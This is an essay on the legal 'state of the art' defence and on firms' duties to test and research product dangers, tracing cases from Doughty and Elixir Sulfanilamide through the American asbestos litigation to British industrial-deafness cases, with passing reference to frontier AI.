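# The "state of the art" defence and the duty to create safety knowledge, from asbestos to frontier AI

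## What the law can expect a firm to know

The state of the art defence is the argument that a firm should not be liable for a harm because, when it acted, nobody could have known of the danger or of a way to avoid it. Drug makers, asbestos producers and factory owners have relied on this defence, and developers of artificial intelligence, who now face lawsuits, may do so too. Whether it succeeds depends on the knowledge standard, the rule that determines what knowledge a court or regulator will treat the firm as having had. That standard can be limited to what other firms in the trade did, or it can extend to facts that nobody had discovered but that the firm would have discovered by looking.

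An accident in an English factory shows the difficulty on a small scale. Pearce (1963) described it for the Court of Appeal in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd*. The factory hardened metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade, with loose asbestos cement covers to keep the heat in. Somebody knocked a cover into one of the baths. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men went closer to see where the cover had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and injured the bystanders, including Doughty. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years. Imperial Chemical Industries, which had installed similar covers, ran experiments only after the accident. It found that the material gives off water, which turns to steam, when immersed in the liquid and heated above 500 degrees, so any cover that went under would cause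 an eruption.

The trial judge awarded Doughty £150. The Court of Appeal overturned the award because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen the eruption. But the employer would have discovered the danger if it had deliberately dropped a cover into a bath while the room was empty.

### Four levels of expectation

At a minimum, a court could have expected Doughty's employer to follow industry custom, meaning what firms in the trade commonly do. The employer had done so by buying the covers from reputable makers for the purpose for which it used them.

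A court could have gone further and held the firm to the best existing knowledge, whether or not the trade had taken notice of it. "State of the art" usually means this knowledge, though statutes and judges sometimes define the phrase differently. It can be a much stricter standard than "best practice", which means the methods that the trade itself accepts as the best available. In Doughty's case the stricter standard would probably have changed nothing, since on the evidence nobody thought it was unsafe to immerse the covers.

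A still more demanding standard holds a firm to what its own testing would have revealed. This duty to investigate the dangers of one's own product or activity is the one that might have saved Doughty, although it is debatable whether it should have fallen on his employer or on the companies that made and sold the covers. A research duty goes further and requires a firm to produce new general knowledge about dangers or safeguards, such as a study of how cement compounds of every sort break down under heat. People often confuse the two duties, but testing is naturally limited to the product being tested, while research has no such limit and its results help competitors as much as the firm that paid for them.

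When a court decides that a firm should have read a journal or run a test, it treats the firm as knowing what it would have learned, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. For example, Massachusetts courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field. They excuse it for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or could not have been discovered by reasonable testing before sale. This rule requires manufacturers to do reasonable testing, but not research beyond that.

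An American disaster of 1937 shows how far apart these expectations can be. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history written for the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee set out to sell the infection drug sulfanilamide as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company then sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people died.

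The law at the time did not require safety tests on new drugs, so the company broke no rule by skipping them. But medical journals had already published several studies indicating that diethylene glycol was toxic and could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal. The firm's owner said that he and his chemists "not once could have foreseen the unlooked-for results". This is the state of the art defence in lay terms, and it fails here because the company had not read the published studies. There is no need to ask what it should have tested or what new science it should have produced.

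### Knowing the danger without knowing the remedy

The same episode shows that knowing a product is dangerous is different from knowing how to prevent or treat the harm. Within weeks of the first shipments, the American Medical Association's laboratory had isolated the poison, so physicians knew what was killing their patients. But Ballentine writes that there was no known antidote or treatment for those who had already swallowed it. A firm can likewise be certain that its product harms people and be unable to make it harmless. In Doughty's case, by contrast, the difficulty was discovering the danger from the covers, because the precaution was obvious once the employer knew about it.

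A defendant may therefore plead that nobody could have known its product was dangerous, or that everyone knew but nobody could make it safer. The second plea is usually weaker, because a firm that knows of a danger it cannot remove can still warn people or stop selling, which a firm that suspects nothing has no reason to do.

### Negligence, strict liability and regulation

Claims for accidental injury in Britain and the United States usually begin with negligence, which makes a firm liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a firm owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The duty therefore depends partly on what the firm can be expected to know.

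The firm must also have been able to foresee the right kind of danger. Doughty's lawyer pointed out that everybody knew molten salt could splash and burn, and argued that an eruption was only a larger splash. Pearce rejected this because a chemical change beneath the surface was a new and unexpected factor. He contrasted *Hughes v. Lord Advocate*, in which a lamp left beside a hole in the road caused an explosion that burned a child. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held the defendant liable because a lamp was a known source of danger, even though it caused harm in an unusual way. An awkward consequence of these decisions is that a firm that has studied its product and found it hazardous may be liable for hazards it did not quite foresee, while a firm that has never suspected its product may escape liability unless the court asks whether it ought to have suspected.

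Strict liability, at least in its pure form, removes that advantage by making a firm pay for harm without proof that it failed to take reasonable care. Diplock, who sat with Pearce, objected that the trial judge's reasoning would have this effect. If the employer had to ensure that nothing capable of exploding ever entered the bath, whether or not it knew or ought to have known of the danger, then it used the furnace at its own peril and no amount of checking would protect it. He thought this unacceptable in the law of negligence. For victims, the attraction of strict liability is that they don't have to prove carelessness. It also gives a firm a reason to look for dangers, since the firm pays for the ones it misses.

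American courts impose strict liability on certain abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges hesitate to add to the list. They describe product liability, which is also called "strict", as a mixture in which some rules work much like negligence. The clearest example is a claim for failure to warn. It is hard to say that a maker should have warned of a danger no one could have known about, so these claims depend partly on what could have been known, even though strict liability was meant to apply regardless of knowledge.

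A legislature or agency can impose regulatory duties on firms and penalise breaches even when no one has been hurt. When the elixir was sold, no such duty required its maker to show that it was safe. The FDA could seize the stock only for misbranding, on the ground that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none. Ballentine points out that the agency would have had no legal authority to recover the product if the company had called it a "solution". Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required makers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Under such a rule, a firm cannot sell a product until it has produced the knowledge that the product is safe.

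Courts also use regulation to judge negligence. They treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they typically regard compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

### How much care is reasonable

The best-known attempt to say how much care negligence requires comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the man in charge had left the afternoon before. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the barge breaking away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions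 (B). A firm that omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

He put no figures into the formula, and offered it as a way to make the idea clearer. He required a man aboard during daylight working hours because barges were constantly on the move in the crowded wartime harbour, but left open whether custom should settle the matter at night.

Suppose a guard for a machine costs $10,000 and would prevent an accident costing $2 million. If the chance of the accident is 1 per cent, P × L is $20,000 and the firm must fit the guard, but if the chance is 0.2 per cent, P × L is only $4,000 and the firm does not have to.

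This calculation takes P as given, but a firm that has never investigated the danger has no good figure for P. Suppose one machine in ten has a hidden defect that produces the 1 per cent chance, and the rest are harmless. For an unexamined machine, the chance is then 0.1 per cent and P × L is $2,000, so the firm may leave off the $10,000 guard. Now suppose a $500 test reveals the defect. One time in ten, the firm will find it and can spend $10,000 on a guard to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. The test therefore saves an average of $1,000 per machine, twice what it costs, so by the same arithmetic the firm is negligent if it doesn't test.

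Hand did not take this step, since everybody knew that barges break loose, but it follows from his reasoning and grounds the testing duty in ordinary negligence. His reasoning supports the research duty much less. If a study costs $5 million and would spare each of a hundred firms $100,000 in losses, it is worth doing for the trade as a whole but not for any single firm. A court that weighs one defendant's burden against the harm its own conduct threatens will not find that defendant careless for not doing the study.

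### The T.J. Hooper

Fifteen years before the barge case, the same judge had dealt with a firm that pleaded industry custom. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a place of refuge, in fair weather around midnight on 8 March. The next day they ran into a gale off Atlantic City, and each lost a barge. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter at the breakwater. The government broadcast weather forecasts from Arlington twice a day, and in the trial decision, *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931) found from the testimony of three of the four masters that they had put in because of radio reports. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had their own radios, one of them home-made, but neither worked. Coxe found both tugs unseaworthy (unfit for the voyage) because they lacked a working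 radio.

The tugs' owner appealed and lost. No statute required such tugs to carry radio receivers, and the trade had not yet generally adopted them. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held that this did not settle the matter, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are so imperative that a firm cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else omitted them too.

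Some tugs of the day did carry radios, and the judges disagreed about whether this amounted to a custom. One witness told Coxe that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had sets, and Coxe called their use almost a universal practice. Hand concluded that there was no custom at all, because only one line equipped its own tugs while the rest relied on their crews to supply the sets. But some had thought radios necessary, and Hand was content to hold that they were right. He therefore did not need his famous remark about a lagging trade to decide the case.

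Later courts adopted the idea that a whole trade can lag behind reasonable care. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a glaucoma test that the profession did not routinely give at that age. But in *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), a federal appeals court warned against finding that a whole trade had lagged unless there was good reason to do so. Either way, a firm that falls below custom will usually look careless, while meeting custom helps a firm's defence but is not enough on its own.

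The decision is easy to read too broadly. Hand stressed that an adequate radio set could be had at small cost and was reasonably reliable if kept up. Sailors had always known about gales, but the remedy was recent and the owner had been slow to provide it. Hand condemned that delay and, in the terms used above, moved the standard from industry custom to the best existing methods. Nothing in the opinion suggests that a tug owner in 1890 should have developed radio or funded its development.

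### Who must prove it, and as of when

In a negligence claim the injured person has to prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care, which includes showing that the danger was foreseeable. If nobody investigated the danger, there may be no report or memorandum to show this, and the lack of evidence favours the firm. When the burden of proof is on the firm, the lack of evidence counts against it, as it did against the barge owner in the tug case. The owner's contracts excused it if it had used reasonable means to make the barges seaworthy, but Hand rejected the excuse because the record did not affirmatively show diligence in examining them.

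The California Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) brought the same issue into product law. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a manufacturer can defend against a strict liability claim for failure to warn by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the risk. The European Union's development risk defence is a statutory version, which the producer must also prove. It covers only defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under both defences, a firm must prove more than that it, or its competitors, did not know of the risk.

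The date of an accident matters because knowledge accumulates. Pearce quoted an earlier judgment that after the event "even a fool is wise", and he judged Doughty's employer on what it could have foreseen on the day. An employer who let a cover slide into the bath after hearing of the experiments could not have argued that the danger was unforeseeable, even if the accident had been identical.

The choice of date is harder for products, since years can separate design, sale, injury and trial. California courts consider what was known or knowable when the maker manufactured and distributed the product, and Mosk later applied this rule to prescription drugs in *Carlin v. Superior Court*. Some states add a continuing duty to warn of risks discovered after the sale, so a firm that was not at fault at the time of sale may still become liable if it later fails to warn. The choice of date can decide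 cases about materials such as asbestos, which can cause disease decades after exposure.

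## Asbestos: American courts accept, reject and restore the defence

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos dust, forced him to stop. At the end of a working day he blew dust out of his nose by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates thought it dissolved in the lungs. Surgeons removed his right lung in 1970, and doctors found mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos also causes. He sued eleven manufacturers but died before the trial, and his widow took over the case.

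In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. Asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear, so Borel must have contracted it well before then, when, they said, they had nothing to warn him about. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, rejected this defence.

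### What an expert would have known

The medical literature weakened the manufacturers' defence. In 1924 a doctor in England described asbestosis in a textile worker, and dozens of articles on asbestos and health appeared before 1935. By 1934 there were reports of the disease in American insulation workers. The US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories in 1938. The manufacturers' own expert witness agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s.

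One study supported the manufacturers. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, which is usually too short for the disease to show. The researchers cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced more illness. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a survey of 1,522 members of an insulators' union around New York. They found signs of asbestosis in almost half of the men they examined, and in over 90 per cent of those with more than forty years' experience. The survey relied on chest X-rays, so a manufacturer could probably have commissioned a similar one years earlier.

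According to the evidence at trial, no manufacturer had ever tested the effect of its products on the workers who used them, or checked whether the dust exceeded the limits that a body of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947.

The Fifth Circuit held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. An expert must at least keep up with the science, so the law presumed that the manufacturers knew what the journals contained. They also had to test their products, with research and experiments in proportion to the danger, and could not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". The companies objected that the trial judge had implied an independent duty to test, and the appeal judges replied that this duty was well established.

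The literature alone was probably enough to defeat the defence. The duty to test still mattered because much of the early evidence came from textile mills, and a manufacturer could argue that insulation work was different. A firm that had measured the dust around insulation workers, or X-rayed them, would have known whether the mill studies applied.

The judges also pointed out that no manufacturer had tried to find out whether the recommended dust limits were accurate. Measuring dust against a published limit is ordinary testing of one's own product, but checking the limit itself is closer to research, because every asbestos company can use the result. The judges did not distinguish between the two, and it may not be possible to do so for a material that a whole industry sells in much the same form.

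The jury set the damages at $79,436.24 and held all six remaining manufacturers strictly liable, but it cleared two of them of negligence over the same failure to warn. The judges called this puzzling, since negligence and strict liability are essentially alike in a warning case, but they let the verdict stand because American law does not require general verdicts to be consistent. So the state of the art defence was open to the manufacturers in principle, even under strict liability, but they lost because the danger was foreseeable.

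Three of the manufacturers asked for a rehearing because they had put cautions on their packages in 1964 and 1966. The labels said that inhaling asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods "may be harmful" and told workers to avoid breathing the dust. The judges called that advice black humour, since insulation workers could not avoid the dust, and noted that the labels did not mention fatal illness. Borel's disease was already irreversible when the labels appeared.

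### Research that the companies controlled

The decision in *Borel* rested on what scientists had published. Later in the 1970s, lawyers for other asbestos workers obtained company letters from the 1930s showing that manufacturers had tried to influence what was published. In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* wrote to Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, that the magazine had, at his request, published nothing about asbestosis. Simpson told Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible.

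The following year a group of companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on the condition that they owned the results and decided whether to publish them. The laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported to them in 1943 that an unusual number of mice had developed lung tumours after breathing asbestos. He considered the experiment inconclusive and wanted to do a better one. The account published in 1951, after his death, omitted the tumours.

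Medical journals covered asbestosis extensively, so these documents do not show that the industry hid the disease from the world. They are more damaging to the industry on cancer, for which the published evidence remained limited for longer.

They also expose a weakness in any defence that rests on published knowledge. A firm that has unpublished results about its own product knows of the danger, whatever the journals contain. But suppose that large companies keep a finding out of print and a worker sues a small competitor that never saw it. The competitor can truthfully plead that it was not in the literature, and the worker may lose because of what other firms hid. A company that declines to pay for a study is even harder to catch, because there is no suppressed document for a lawyer to find.

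### New Jersey bars the defence

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the defence. About sixty workers or their survivors had brought six lawsuits, some over exposure that went back to the 1930s. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s American doctors had believed the danger was confined to textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. The court assumed, without deciding, that this was true, and held unanimously that it did not excuse a failure to warn under strict liability.

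New Jersey courts had already taken the view that in strict liability cases the judge should assume the manufacturer knew of the danger, then ask whether the product was reasonably safe to sell without a warning. The manufacturers argued that this assumption should cover only knowledge that existed at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed because strict liability is about the product, not the seller's excuses. It quoted the legal scholar Page Keeton, who asked why a firm that must pay for a risk only a genius could have discovered should not also pay for an equal risk nobody could have discovered.

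The court then defended the rule as policy, arguing first that a product's price should include the cost of the injuries it causes. It reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against these injuries and pass the premium on to its customers. The manufacturers answered that nobody can price an unpredicted hazard, so the public would bear the cost through higher premiums generally. The judges saw some truth in this but thought that spreading the cost was better than leaving the whole loss with the people who fell sick.

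This is more convincing as a point about fairness than about prices. The price of insulation in 1940 could not have included the cost of a disease that insurers did not know about, so someone other than the original buyers must pay decades later, if the firm is still solvent. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy protection seven weeks after the decision. The decision was hardly to blame, since the company faced thousands of claims across the country, but the bankruptcy shows that a manufacturer cannot always spread a loss of this size.

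The court's argument about research bears most directly on whether firms must create safety knowledge. The court reasoned that the state of the art depends partly on how much industry spends on safety research, whereas the manufacturers had treated it as independent of their own conduct. If manufacturers have to pay for harm from hazards they fail to discover, they have a reason to spend more on research.

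This fits asbestos well, because the manufacturers paid for some of the research and controlled its publication. The rule also removes the advantage that ignorance can give a firm in negligence, because the firm is liable whether or not it has investigated. But the rule cannot lead firms to discover dangers that no affordable research would have revealed. For those dangers it only transfers money from firms to injured people, and it may discourage firms from selling useful new products. The 1982 decision also came too late to affect what anyone studied in 1935.

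Finally, the judges wanted to spare juries an inquiry into what scientists could have known. Each side would have to hire experts in the history of science to speculate about what could have been discovered in a given year. Because it would be unfair to excuse a manufacturer whose neglect of research had kept the danger hidden, the experts would also have to say what scientists would have discovered if the industry had spent the proper amount in earlier years.

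The judges were right that this last question is close to unanswerable. It is easier to ask what existing tests would have shown, and the jury in *Borel* had handled a question like that. Barring the defence also did not always keep the history out of court, since a worker who wanted punitive damages still had to show how badly the manufacturer had behaved. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a blog post critical of the decision, describes a trial in which the plaintiff's lawyers gave up the benefit of *Beshada* to seek such damages, tried the case on negligence and lost. One verdict, reported by a critic, proves little about the industry, but it suggests that the rule could affect who won.

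### The retreat in *Feldman*

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court largely abandoned its earlier reasoning. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the tetracycline antibiotic Declomycin for childhood infections between 1960 and 1963, and her teeth grew in grey. The manufacturer, Lederle, said that nobody had known of this side effect when it sold the drug.

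The trial was the sort of historical inquiry that the judges in *Beshada* had wanted to avoid. Feldman's expert cited a 1956 article reporting that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. He also cited a 1959 report that 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis had dark stains on their teeth after massive doses. He thought Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert replied that before 1962 the literature on staining concerned only cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses, and that permanent teeth developing when Declomycin went on sale in 1959 would take two and a half years to come through. He said that only controlled studies could have settled the question.

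In November 1962 Lederle proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines. The Food and Drug Administration approved it for the others but not for Declomycin, because there was practically no clinical evidence against that drug. Eight doctors complained to Lederle about the drug during 1963, and the company added the warning that December.

The jury found for Lederle. The New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back, but it moved towards the manufacturers' position on the legal principle, holding that a drug maker must warn of dangers it knew of or should have known of from information reasonably available or obtainable. The judges, three of whom had joined the unanimous opinion in *Beshada*, said they would not agree with that decision if it meant that knowledge never mattered in warning cases, and they confined it to its own circumstances.

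The court still held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge, as in *Borel*, and in fields that affect public health the law may expect them to seek information about how people use their products. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers can be enough to require a warning, even if no scientist has published anything, and the manufacturer cannot wait for definitive proof that its product is the cause. The court also required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably available or obtainable at the time. The manufacturer is usually best placed to show this, since it is the expert and often does the testing. This partly addresses the concern about neglected research, because a firm that did no research will find it hard to prove that the information was unobtainable.

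Asbestos manufacturers in New Jersey gained nothing from the change. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), a federal district judge in New Jersey ruled that state law still barred them from using the defence, and that a rule aimed only at them would not violate their right to equal protection. An opinion that New Jersey Courts released in 2020 still cited *Beshada* as the authority for holding manufacturers strictly liable for dangers that were undiscoverable at the time. A special rule for asbestos is easier to defend as a way to shorten trials than as a principle, because the evidence that manufacturers could have known of the dangers was so strong that refusing to hear the argument again in every trial caused little injustice.

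### California and the majority rule

The leading modern statement of the defence comes from another asbestos case. Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near men installing and removing insulation. The trial judge refused to let the manufacturers present state of the art evidence. They argued that it would then be unfair to let Anderson claim failure to warn, because they could not answer him without that evidence. The judge barred the claim without giving reasons, and the jury found for the manufacturers. The California Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial, at which Anderson could make his claim and the manufacturers could use the evidence.

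As in *Borel*, a manufacturer is liable only for failing to warn of dangers that were known or knowable, but the California Supreme Court insisted that this standard still differed from negligence. Suppose a manufacturer's own tests find no danger, but other scientists have found one. In a negligence case, a jury might think it reasonable for the firm to trust its own results and give no warning. Under strict liability, the firm must pay damages because the scientific community knew of the danger. The law therefore treats a firm as knowing what other scientists have found, plus any further dangers its own tests reveal.

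The court defined the standard as the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge available". Read narrowly, this covers only existing knowledge, so it would excuse a firm whose product nobody had studied. The judges probably did not intend that, because they also described the defence as covering risks that nobody could have known by applying the science of the time. A test using existing methods applies that science, so the defence would not cover a risk that such a test would have revealed.

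Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the distinction between failure to warn and negligence often had little substance. He suggested that the court consider treating failure to warn simply as negligence. Failing that, he wanted judges to exclude state of the art evidence whenever a worker could prove that the manufacturer actually knew of the danger. His rule would cover companies that hid their own results, but it would not help a worker whose employer had bought from a firm that did not know of the danger because it had not investigated.

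By 1991 only a small minority of states still held that a manufacturer's ignorance was irrelevant. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the majority view into its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Restatements summarise the law and bind no one until a court adopts them, but judges often follow them. Under section 2, a product is defective for lack of a warning only if a reasonable warning could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The official commentary requires the injured person to prove foreseeability, which is less generous to that person than *Feldman*. It also treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

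The same year, Massachusetts's highest court stopped presuming that manufacturers knew of every risk and adopted the reasonable-testing rule described earlier. It did so in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corporation*, a case about silicone breast implants. The verdict against Baxter still stood because the jury had also found the company negligent.

### Warning of the unknowable

Critics of *Beshada* thought it absurd to require warnings about unknowable dangers. The California Supreme Court asked, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" If every product without a warning were defective, anyone hurt by an unlabelled product could recover, and the manufacturer would become an insurer of everyone who used it. Manufacturers might protect themselves by printing warnings so broad that nobody could act on them. The judges in *Feldman* similarly said that warning people a product may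 have an unknowable danger gives them no information.

The judges in *Beshada* conceded that the manufacturers could not have given the warning, and that failing to give it was not unreasonable. They called the phrase "duty to warn" misleading, because they required the manufacturers only to pay. Someone has to bear the cost of an illness that nobody foresaw, and the worker who breathed the dust has a stronger claim to be spared it than the company that sold the product at a profit.

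The critics are right that this has little to do with warnings. Once the duty is only a duty to pay, "failure to warn" becomes a label for compulsory insurance, with manufacturers as the insurers. The California Supreme Court doubted that manufacturers were suited to that role. It quoted the scholar John Wade, who asked how anyone could calculate a premium for an unknowable hazard and pointed out that the firm is no better able to insure against it than the victim. That is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't show that the victim should bear the loss. A public compensation fund could pay the sick without pretending that manufacturers should have warned of unknowable hazards, though a fund financed by general taxation would give manufacturers no reason to look for dangers.

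### What American law requires by way of testing

In most states, a manufacturer must keep up with the science that bears on its product and do reasonable testing before sale, using the methods of the time and in proportion to the danger. It cannot rely on its competitors' failure to test, because the lesson of *The T.J. Hooper* also applies to knowledge. Decades before *Anderson*, the California Supreme Court had treated a manufacturer as negligent if it omitted reasonable tests that would have revealed a defect, and had not required the injured person to prove what tests other manufacturers used.

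Asbestosis can take more than twenty years to appear, and no laboratory can test a new material for that long before anyone sells it. The Navy survey of 1945 was misleading because of this delay, even though it covered workers in shipyards. To find out whether a product causes slow diseases, a manufacturer has to follow the people who use it, and the language in *Feldman* about seeking out information suggests that the law may expect this too.

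Failing to test is usually not enough on its own to make a manufacturer liable. Borel's lawyers listed it as a separate act of negligence, but the appeal judges used the duty to test mainly to decide whether the danger was foreseeable. Under the *Restatement* commentary, a seller is liable for inadequate testing only if it leads to a defect that causes harm. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corporation* (1999), another breast implant case, a California appeal court refused to recognise an independent duty to do long-term testing where nobody knew what the tests would have shown. Courts vary in whether they let a plaintiff plead failure to test as a separate claim, but the failure has to be connected to the injury, so a firm owes no damages for failing to test if no reasonable test would have revealed the harm.

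To make that connection, the injured person has to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the danger, that the firm would then have had to warn, and that the warning would have prevented the injury. New Jersey courts help with the last step by presuming that a worker who receives an adequate warning will follow it, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The first step is the hardest because it concerns the result of a test that nobody ran. Borel's widow could rely on Selikoff's survey, which showed what the manufacturers would probably have found. Without such a study, a manufacturer's failure to investigate can still protect it, unless the court makes the manufacturer prove that there was nothing to discover.

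## Factory noise in Britain: whether large firms are held to more

In English negligence law, a firm that knows more than its competitors may have to do more than they do. The rule comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). An engineering worker whose job exposed him to mineral oil had died of scrotal cancer. His employer knew of the risk but had not warned the workforce or arranged regular medical examinations.

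The trial judge, Swanwick, asked what a reasonable and prudent employer would have done given what he knew or should have known. Such an employer may follow a general practice long followed without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it is clearly bad. While knowledge is developing, he must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply what he learns. If he has "greater than average knowledge of the risks", he may have to take more than the average precautions. He must also weigh the likelihood and gravity of injury against the cost and probable effectiveness of the precautions, much as in Hand's formula.

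Every employer must therefore meet at least the standard set by what he ought to know, and any greater knowledge he actually has can raise that standard. Both sides accepted this test in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about noise in knitting factories. They disagreed about what counts as greater knowledge, and about how long an employer can rely on official guidance that describes itself as imperfect.

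### When a whole industry does nothing

Swanwick's test did not quite fit industrial deafness. People had known for over a century that loud noise damages hearing, so no employer could claim that leaving workers unprotected had caused no mishap. But for most of that time, hardly anyone thought employers should do anything about it.

Mustill faced this problem in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984). The claimants were fitters and labourers from shipyards in the north-east of England, and according to legalguide.ie some had worked there since the 1930s. Mustill held that an employer is not liable for a risk that people at the time regard as an inescapable feature of the industry, but that better knowledge, new technology or a change in social attitudes can later oblige the employer to deal with it. He relied on *Morris v West Hartlepool Steam Navigation* (1956), a case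 about unguarded hatches on ships, for the principle that an employer cannot escape liability just by proving that others were equally negligent, although industry practice influences the standard.

Mustill applied the same approach to employers who had failed to look for facts that were not obvious. He wrote that an employer must keep up to date, but that a court "must be slow to blame him for not ploughing a lone furrow".

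Mustill held that the shipyards' inaction became negligent in 1963. The Ministry of Labour had just published *Noise and the Worker*, a pamphlet in which it told employers to protect their workers, and reasonably effective ear muffs were available. An earplug had come on to the British market in 1951, but Mustill thought that only a really enlightened employer would have begun to ask questions then. Like Hand, he was prepared to find a whole trade negligent, but he allowed this one twelve years from the earplug's arrival to act. The men received compensation only for the hearing they lost after 1963, and much of the damage had occurred earlier. Courts still use the date. *Abbott and Others v MoD* (2026), a High Court judgment on claims by former members of the armed forces, quotes it.

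### The knitting factories

By the 1970s the argument had moved to lower levels of noise. Mrs Baker started work at a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For eighteen years the noise around her averaged about 85 decibels over the working day and never substantially exceeded 86. Every extra 3 decibels doubles the energy of the sound. She suffered a slight hearing loss, for which the trial judge would have awarded £5,000 if her employer had been at fault. Her claim was one of several test cases. *Textile "low level" deafness test cases*, a note by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for injured workers, put the number of similar claims in the textile industry at more than 4,000.

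The employers relied on the Department of Employment's 1972 code of practice, which said that noise should not exceed 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The code also said that its limits were "not in themselves guaranteed to remove all risk", because people vary greatly in how easily noise damages their hearing. Employers were to treat the limit as the maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one.

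The code drew on research by William Burns, a professor of physiology, and D. W. Robinson of the government's National Physical Laboratory. From 1973 employers could also use tables of their results to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at a given noise level. An international standard followed in 1975 and a British one in 1976. The science hardly changed after that, but official policy did. The European Commission proposed a general limit of 85 decibels in 1982 and withdrew it two years later. A weaker directive of 1986 required employers to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels, and British regulations put it into effect on 1 January 1990.

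The courts had to decide when, before 1990, a reasonable employer should have protected workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. They gave these dates for negligence:

| Employer | Trial judge, 2007 | Court of Appeal, 2009 | Supreme Court, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Warwick, a small firm | 1 January 1990 | January 1988 | 1 January 1990 |
| Quantum, which had taken over liability for Baker's employer | 1 January 1990 | Late 1983 | 1 January 1990 |
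| Meridian (part of Courtaulds) and Pretty Polly | Start of 1985 | Late 1983 | Start of 1985 |

The trial judge, Inglis, thought average employers could rely on the code until they learned of the new directive from a 1987 government consultation paper. He then allowed about two years to introduce protection. The Court of Appeal allowed only six to nine months. It also held all the employers to an earlier date, January 1978, under the Factories Act 1961, which required them to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. On that basis it awarded Baker two-thirds of the £5,000. The Supreme Court overturned that award.

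The two large companies did not have to pay anyone in these cases, because none of their employees proved that work had damaged their hearing. Their dates mattered for the other claims awaiting the outcome of the test cases.

### Whether the official limit was enough

The Supreme Court divided three to two. Mance, Dyson and Saville held that an average employer could rely on the code as clear official guidance until the late 1980s. Engineers testified that they had always advised clients to work to 90 decibels and had never known an employer to use the statistical tables. Government inspectors concentrated on workplaces above the limit, where many people still worked.

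Mance added that the tables gave no obvious noise level below which protection was unnecessary. For 60-year-olds exposed for forty years, they showed an extra 6 per cent with impaired hearing at 86 decibels, 5 per cent at 85 and 4 per cent at 84. If employers had been required to act on any measurable risk, they would have had to protect people at levels that hardly anybody then thought dangerous.

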